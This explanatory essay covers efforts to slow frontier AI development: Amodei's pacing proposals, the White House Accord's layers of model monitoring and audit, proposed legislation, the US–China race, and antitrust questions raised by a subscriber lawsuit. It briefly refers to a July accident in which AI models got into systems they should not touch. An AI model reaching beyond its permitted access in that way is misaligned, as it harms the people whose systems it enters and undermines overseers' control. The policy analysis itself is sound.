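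2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, without waiting for anyone. A company can afford to do this because admitting evaluators costs it little speed, and recruits or customers may reward it. The second step is different. If one company limits its speed and the others don't, it falls behind, and the field as a whole may be hardly any slower. The third step has the same problem with countries in place of companies. (Amodei also wanted a waiver from antitrust law for the second step, since rivals may not be free to agree on a slower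 pace.)

The first step makes the others easier, because evaluators would soon notice if a company broke a promise to go slowly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint often depends on detecting broken promises early.

Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors work for the government, and the bank can't remove them. Evaluators who are there at a company's voluntary invitation depend on its goodwill, like the auditors in Gujarat who were hired by the factories they audited. Amodei wants governments to require every frontier developer to have embedded evaluators, which would partly fix this weakness.

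### How rivals and governments responded

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four largest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. The next day he added that companies did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to start on safety measures.

Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated an earlier suggestion that developers let their competitors test new models before release. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a reason to look for them, but they also have a reason to exaggerate what they find, and they would see each other's work early. Hassabis preferred an industry-wide standards body. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, it would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

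The third step could work only if the American and Chinese governments cooperated, but President Trump and Chinese state media both rejected a slowdown. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". The charge has some basis, since Amodei wanted China to cooperate on safety while the United States kept restricting China's access to advanced chips.

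### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Each promised four layers of control:

- Technical controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from breaking into other systems.
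- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives the reports.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

The accord has no legal force and no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common auditor or single testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass while meeting very different standards. Microsoft and Amazon's founder were represented at the meeting but did not sign.

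The accord also sets no limit on the speed of development, so Gan does not expect it to slow the race. The four layers may still prevent accidents like the one in July, since they address failures in which models get into systems they should not touch. They do much less to reduce the pressure to build the next model before anybody understands the last one.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, goes further and proposes legislation for frontier developers only. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports his view that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. He proposes five principles:

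| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess a frontier model when they begin to train it and when they begin to use it internally, as well as before release, and report serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Have a government agency or licensed outsiders test models, and let regulators block the training, use or release of one that is too dangerous |
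| Embedded evaluators | Require every frontier developer to admit them |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | Make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work |
| Pacing the frontier | Let regulators block models that pass a given level of capability unless safety has improved to match |

The fourth and fifth principles are the common rules on speed that the accord lacks. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power but does not propose a specific one. A regulator would have to choose a threshold and defend it against companies that know far more about their models than the regulator does.

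The waiting period slows a company more when the new model is more useful for research. Suppose researchers work 1.5 times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In 90 days with the old model, they do as much as they could do in 60 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back 30 days. If they work three times as fast with the new model, the same wait sets them back 60 days. The rule therefore slows companies most when AI is speeding up AI research most, which is the situation that Amodei fears.

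Anthropic has begun to follow a weaker version of the rule. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on more capable ones. In the example, this costs about 5 days if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and about 9 if it makes research three times as fast. Anthropic has also:

- delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, which means making it behave as intended;
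- moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow;
- started working with embedded evaluators.

Amodei describes the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If that is right, Anthropic could not repeat the delay many times without falling behind its competitors, and slowing development further would require a law.

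Anthropic's rivals have adopted the less demanding parts of the plan. OpenAI has promised to admit evaluators, and four companies besides Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted outside audits by signing the accord. None of them promised in the accord to wait before using a new model to build the next one.

### A shared problem or a protected lead

These events look like rivals admitting that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) interprets them. The employees of competing companies described the pressure in the same terms, and they asked for a rule that would bind their own employers. As we would expect from the models of racing developers, the companies have acted alone on steps that slow them little, such as letting evaluators in, and have mostly asked for help with steps that would slow them more.

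Others suspect that the leading companies want to protect their position and impress investors. David Sacks, a technology investor, was among those who questioned Amodei's motives in September. The timing gives this suspicion some support. Anthropic filed a draft for a share sale in early June, around the time it called for a way to pause. It sold the shares on November 19 and announced its delay eleven days later.

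Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, adds that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay as a risk to investors in its October prospectus. Anthropic released new models on September 22 and November 9 while calling for a slower pace, and nobody outside the company can check when it originally meant to start training its next model. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the essay came out, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may not explain the rise.

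Much of this evidence fits both interpretations. A company caught in a prisoner's dilemma would also keep releasing models while it asked for a common rule. The prospectus supports Amodei a little, because the delay was probably real, given that a company risks legal trouble if it lies to investors in a prospectus. An essay published after the share sale also could not have raised Anthropic's sale price.

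The proposed rules reveal more about Amodei's motives than the dates do. In his September essay, he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead, so the plan would suit Anthropic very well. But a company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for some of the terms in his second essay. Amodei wants to exempt smaller companies, let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause even when they have obeyed the regulations.

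Both interpretations are probably partly true. A common rule can make the public safer and also protect the profits of the companies it binds. The danger is that the companies will obtain a version that preserves their lead but does little for safety. This could happen if only the companies understand the rule's thresholds, and it would be less likely if a regulator could block a training run.

### The race between countries

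Even if every American developer obeyed a common rule, the rule would not bind Chinese developers. The United States would be in the same position as a company that slows down alone.

American developers could still slow down somewhat. Suppose the best American developer is two months ahead of the next American one and eight months ahead of the best Chinese one. (These numbers are invented.) If the leader slows down alone, it can delay by up to two months before an American rival overtakes it, but if all the American developers slow down together, they can delay by up to eight months before a Chinese company takes the lead. So Amodei's second step is useful even without the third, but he wants an extra year or two, and in this example the second step allows only eight months.

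This is one reason he supports export controls on chips, which could lengthen the American lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. If export controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's level of safety would stay at 0.4.

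The main argument for staying ahead is that whoever leads will shape how everyone uses AI. In a paper about 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can set the rules and norms for AI. An authoritarian government with far better AI might use it to control its own people and threaten others. Trump made the case more bluntly when the accord was signed, saying "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). He expected a winner and a loser, and probably no second place.

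The main argument against racing is that winning is worthless if nobody can control the resulting AI. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, fears that no nation will win an international race to the bottom. Governments that fear falling behind may also accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

Supporters and opponents of an agreement to slow down may want the same things and disagree only about how likely a race is to end in catastrophe. Suppose an American official values controllable AI at 100 if the United States gets it first, at 20 if China does, and a catastrophe at 0. In a race, the United States has a 70 percent chance of coming first. Under an agreement that both countries obey, that chance drops to 50 percent, but the chance of catastrophe falls to 10 percent. The agreement is then worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 54. If the chance of catastrophe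 in a race is 20 percent, racing is worth 0.8 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20), or about 61, so the official prefers to race. If it is 40 percent, racing is worth only about 46, and the official prefers the agreement. The two options are worth the same when the chance is about 29 percent.

This comparison depends on China keeping its word, which many supporters of racing doubt. A country can train a model in secret more easily than it can hide a missile field, and inspectors thorough enough to detect the training might also learn the other side's technical secrets. An agreement would shrink the United States' lead even if nobody cheated. Supporters of an agreement reply that the two countries do not have to trust each other fully at the start. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its existing talks with China to write joint guidelines for rapid advances in AI and to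 prepare ways of verifying compliance.

The White House has taken one small step in this direction by moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. The hotline would let one government warn the other about an accident like the one in July before either mistook it for an attack, though it would not slow anyone down.

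## Antitrust law and agreements between AI developers

If American AI developers agreed among themselves to slow down, they might be breaking antitrust law. The law protects competition, so agreements between rivals to compete less are suspect, even when the rivals say they are acting for the public. Six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, four subscribers sued Anthropic and three of its rivals, accusing them of agreeing to slow down.

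Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts read this as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints, because almost every contract restrains trade in some way. A baker who promises Monday's bread to a hotel, for example, can't sell it to anyone else. In an analysis of agreements to slow AI, the law firm Holland & Knight explains the two ways courts decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

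Some agreements are illegal *per se*, which means a court condemns them without examining their effect on the market. Agreements between two bakers to set a price or to bake fewer loaves are examples. Courts judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*. If two bakers share an oven and agree on who uses it when, a court compares any harm to competition with benefits such as cheaper bread.

An agreement between AI developers to slow down looks like an agreement between bakers to bake fewer loaves. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks that if a court saw it that way, a safety justification probably wouldn't save the agreement. A court would view companies very differently if they funded safety research together but each set its own timetable.

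### The engineers who refused to bid

The rule of reason probably does not let rivals defend an agreement by arguing that it saves lives. American engineers made that argument in the 1970s, and the court rejected it.

In 1964 the National Society of Professional Engineers adopted a code of ethics that banned competitive bidding, as Lexplug's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* recounts. A client had to choose an engineer before discussing the price. When the government sued, the society replied that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public.

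The engineers had a serious argument. According to *National Society Of Professional Engineers v. United States*, their fees came to about 5 percent of construction costs, but their work determined much of the rest. Suppose a building costs $10 million, including a fee of $500,000. An engineer who bids $400,000 and spends less time on the design saves the client $100,000. If the hasty design adds 3 percent to the other $9.5 million, the client pays $285,000 more for construction. A design that is too weak may also kill people who had no part in hiring the engineer.

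The trial court had not investigated whether bidding was dangerous. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the justices held that it didn't need to:

1. The ban stopped every client from comparing prices, whether the project was simple or complicated and whether or not the client was experienced. So it restrained competition on its face.
2. The rule of reason asks only whether an agreement promotes competition or suppresses it.
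3. The society's defence was that competition itself did harm. That confirmed that the ban was meant to suppress competition.
4. Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act. An industry that wants an exception has to ask Congress for one.

Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the opinion, made a close version of the invisible-hand argument part of the law. He reasoned that when customers can choose among offers, every part of the bargain improves, including safety. He accepted that there might be exceptions, but wrote that "the statutory policy precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad".

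His explanation applies to the client, who can turn down an engineer with a bad record, but not to the people who will later walk under the bridge, because they have no part in the bargain. The Court also refused to make an exception for them, though engineers often work on projects that affect public safety. In terms of the invisible-hand argument, a court will examine line 2, whether competitors still have to serve their customers to earn more, but it assumes line 4, that the harm is smaller than the good.

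If an agreement between AI developers costs their customers $5 million but prevents $50 million of expected harm to other people, a court that follows the *Engineers* case considers only the cost to customers.

All eight justices who took part agreed that the ban was illegal. Harry Blackmun, joined by William Rehnquist, thought the majority's reasoning went too far, because a profession might need some ethical rules that reduce competition a little. The majority was stricter, but it said that ethical rules can survive if they regulate competition in a way that promotes it, and that the society could ask for permission to adopt a guideline against deceptively low bids. Individual engineers could still refuse to bid, but the society couldn't forbid its members from bidding, as Quinn (1980) told his fellow engineers in *The United States Supreme Court Decision*.

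Under antitrust law, AI developers could publish a common test that helps customers compare how safe their models are, since better-informed customers make competition work better. Each developer could also decide by itself not to release a model. It would be much riskier legally for them to agree that nobody will release one before June.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

*Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in federal court in California on September 18, 2026, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) of making such an agreement. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the subscribers who sued say the companies made the agreement in public. They say Amodei's September 12 essay was an offer, which Musk, Altman and Hassabis accepted the same day. They also say a working group of company representatives has met regularly since July.

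The subscribers claim they are paying the same price for models that will improve more slowly than they would have under competition, and they call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Suppose a subscription would be worth $30 a month to someone if models improved at full speed but is worth only $27 at the agreed pace. That subscriber has lost $3 a month, and because the law triples damages in such cases, a court could award $9 for each month. The subscribers admit in their complaint that the alleged agreement has not yet affected any product, since a new model takes months to develop.

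Huamani's (2026) *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports that the subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The Indian Express compares the companies to four carmakers. Each may decide to add a safety feature before releasing its next car, but the four may not agree to hold off making faster cars for several years. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the complaint's claim that the law does not allow "competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is very close to what the Court told the engineers.

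This line creates a problem for companies in a prisoner's dilemma. The law allows each company to be careful on its own, but none has a reason to. An agreement would give them all a reason, but the law may forbid it.

The subscribers still have to prove there was an agreement, and their public evidence looks thin. In 2007 the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit against telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because each might have had its own reasons for staying out. Musk said "Dario is right" but didn't promise to do anything. Altman promised to admit evaluators, but none of the executives named a speed, and Anthropic kept releasing new models. The companies may have agreed to more in private, and if the case gets past its early stages, the subscribers' lawyers can demand records of the working group.

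SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and take it to arbitration, and the subscribers opposed this (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November a judge refused to separate it (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling did not settle whether the companies had agreed to anything. Levine gives December 23 as the date of the first case conference.

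### A waiver, a bill or some guidance

Amodei's September essay asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company thinks its own safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't need one, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

The two companies may both be right, because they may have different agreements in mind. According to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026), the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers it lawful for rivals to test models together or warn one another of threats, but thinks an agreement to slow innovation comes close to the core of what antitrust law forbids. OpenAI's talks seem to be mostly about the first kind of cooperation, while Amodei's plan also needs an agreement to slow down.

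Two senators, the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks, had proposed an exemption in July, before Amodei's essay. Their statement, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), mostly concerns foreign companies that copy American models. But the bill itself, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), goes further. It would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI in order to reduce certain serious risks, including weapons, loss of control and AI that dangerously improves itself. It sets these conditions:

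- The companies must notify the Justice Department in writing before the delay begins.
- Reducing the risk must be their exclusive purpose, which allows for no more than an "insubstantial part" of anything else.
- If somebody sues, the companies have to prove their purpose and good faith.
- The Attorney General can ask a court to stop an agreement that would probably increase the overall risk.

The test of purpose is strict enough that a company that joined a slowdown partly to protect its lead might fail it. In other ways the bill is lenient. The companies have to notify the department but don't need its approval. The notice stays secret, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn of the agreement. The bill's explicit ban on price-fixing applies only to companies that share information, so ruling out price-fixing in agreements to delay depends on the test of purpose.

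*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. By then the exemption had opponents, including Senator Josh Hawley and Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies off the antitrust laws. Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would keep competitors out.

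Ferguson's remark appears in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which also reports that the Justice Department is considering new guidance. The guidance could be modeled on a 2014 statement that assured companies they could share technical information about cyberattacks. However, guidance mainly describes when the government won't act against companies. Subscribers can still sue, and the government did not bring the September case.

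The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) published antitrust experts' anonymous answers on whether agreements to slow AI need special protection. Most opposed an exemption, but many of those would welcome government guidance. One said that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. Another thought the *Engineers* case might bar the government from trading off competition against safety at all, even in guidance. If that is right, guidance can protect joint testing but can't do much for an agreement to slow AI.

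### The case for keeping AI competitive

Competition lowers the price of AI, so more people can afford it. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the price of using a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024. Better chips and methods explain much of the fall, but competition forces sellers to pass their savings on to customers. In May 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a very cheap model, and within weeks Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97 percent and Baidu made two of its own free, though their costs cannot have fallen that much in so short a time.

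Competition also limits companies' power. The writer Cory Doctorow has described how online platforms treat users well at first, then worse and worse once they can't easily leave. A single company that supplied AI to schools, courts and newspapers could do more damage than a bad social network, because it would influence what people read and how they reason. If there are five suppliers, a customer who finds one model biased can use another, an employee who objects to their employer's conduct can work for a rival, and a government that wants to censor AI has to pressure all five companies.

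Newcomers may also find a better way to make AI safe. Hayek's point about scattered knowledge applies to research as well as to the tin market. Nobody knows which safety methods will work, and the best one may come from a company that doesn't exist yet. If the leading developers of 2020 had been able to decide who else could build large models, Anthropic might never have started. When S&P began to rate insurers, it set a stricter standard than the one already in use.

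Companies that write a safety agreement can write it to suit themselves. aicentral, in *The "Safety" Cartel*, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can pass it. Even a fair rule can take a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. A $20 million audit costs 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, and 20 percent for one that earns $100 million.

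The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He compared the politics of AI to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers liked it because it let them sell illegal whisky at high prices. Andreessen thinks that the people who sincerely worry about AI are the Baptists, and that the big companies, which he says want a government-protected cartel, are the bootleggers. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), he and his partner Ben Horowitz defended start-ups against rules that favour large companies.

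Some smaller companies see the slowdown the same way. The Indian Express reports that the French developer Mistral said some leading companies were "pushing for regulation designed to favour them over competitors". Mistral competes with those companies, and Andreessen and Horowitz's firm has invested in Mistral, so Mistral and the two investors have their own interests to defend. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they also propose a way to organize safety talks.

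### What a slowdown would leave alone

The fall in prices is a weaker argument against a slowdown than it looks. The Stanford figures track the price of a fixed level of ability, and companies could still compete to sell existing abilities more cheaply under a limit on the most capable new models. Prices would probably fall less, since companies often use their best models to train small, cheap ones. Customers would also have to wait longer for new abilities. But DeepSeek and Alibaba could still have had their price war under such a limit. An agreement that also set prices or divided up customers would deserve much more suspicion.

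The argument about private power assumes that several companies will still be competing in the end, but in a contest each company is trying to prevent that. If AI speeds up AI research, a leader could use its best model to keep extending its lead until nobody could catch it. A common limit would hold the leader back and might keep its rivals in business. This defence of a slowdown is strongest if the limit lets smaller companies catch up, as Amodei's proposed exemption for them partly would.

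Newcomers can safely try different methods as long as their failures are small. Other engineers can learn from a badly designed bridge and keep building. But if one developer's failure could kill millions of people, each of ten developers trying a different approach to safety also adds a chance of disaster, and in most of the race models, adding developers raises the risk. The case for open entry is therefore strong for AI systems below a dangerous level of ability and much weaker for those above it.

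Bootleggers profited from Prohibition, but we can't tell from that whether the Baptists who supported it were wrong about drink. A company's selfish support for a rule is a good reason to read the rule closely. A rule that makes everybody who passes a certain level of capability wait 90 days looks like a safety measure, while one that reserves powerful models for the members of an industry body looks like a cartel.

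### Who should make the rule

An agreement between AI developers to slow down needs close scrutiny, but courts are badly placed to provide it. To decide whether the slowdown was good for the public, a judge would have to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe from evidence that the companies largely control. If courts accepted safety as a defence, other cartels would plead it too. Under *Engineers*, courts do not weigh that defence and leave the decision to Congress.

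Congress had already given the engineers part of what they wanted. Under the Brooks Act of 1972, federal agencies choose an engineer by qualifications first and negotiate the price afterwards. The society's ban worked in much the same way, but the society imposed it on all clients for its own members' benefit. Congress, which answers to voters, applied its rule only to the government's own contracts.

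A law on the pace of AI would have several advantages over an agreement between developers. An agreement binds only the companies that join, and any of them can leave when the race gets close. A law would also bind newcomers who think the danger is exaggerated, and it can carry penalties. The people who would suffer from a disaster can influence a law through their votes, but they have no part in negotiations between AI companies.

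Legislatures have faults too. Companies lobby them, and a bad law, unlike many bad agreements between rivals, can last for decades. Legislatures are also slow, and President Trump has opposed new regulation, so a law may come too late if Amodei is right about how soon AI agents could do serious damage. In that case the *Engineers* rule has a serious drawback, because it stops the companies from protecting the public when Congress won't.

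In 2020 the US government organized an agreement that let companies coordinate supplies of masks and other medical equipment without breaking antitrust law. Under the Defense Production Act, the Attorney General first had to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work, and the government published the agreement and sponsored the meetings. The Schiff–Banks bill could likewise require approval, instead of notice, for agreements on AI and make their terms public.
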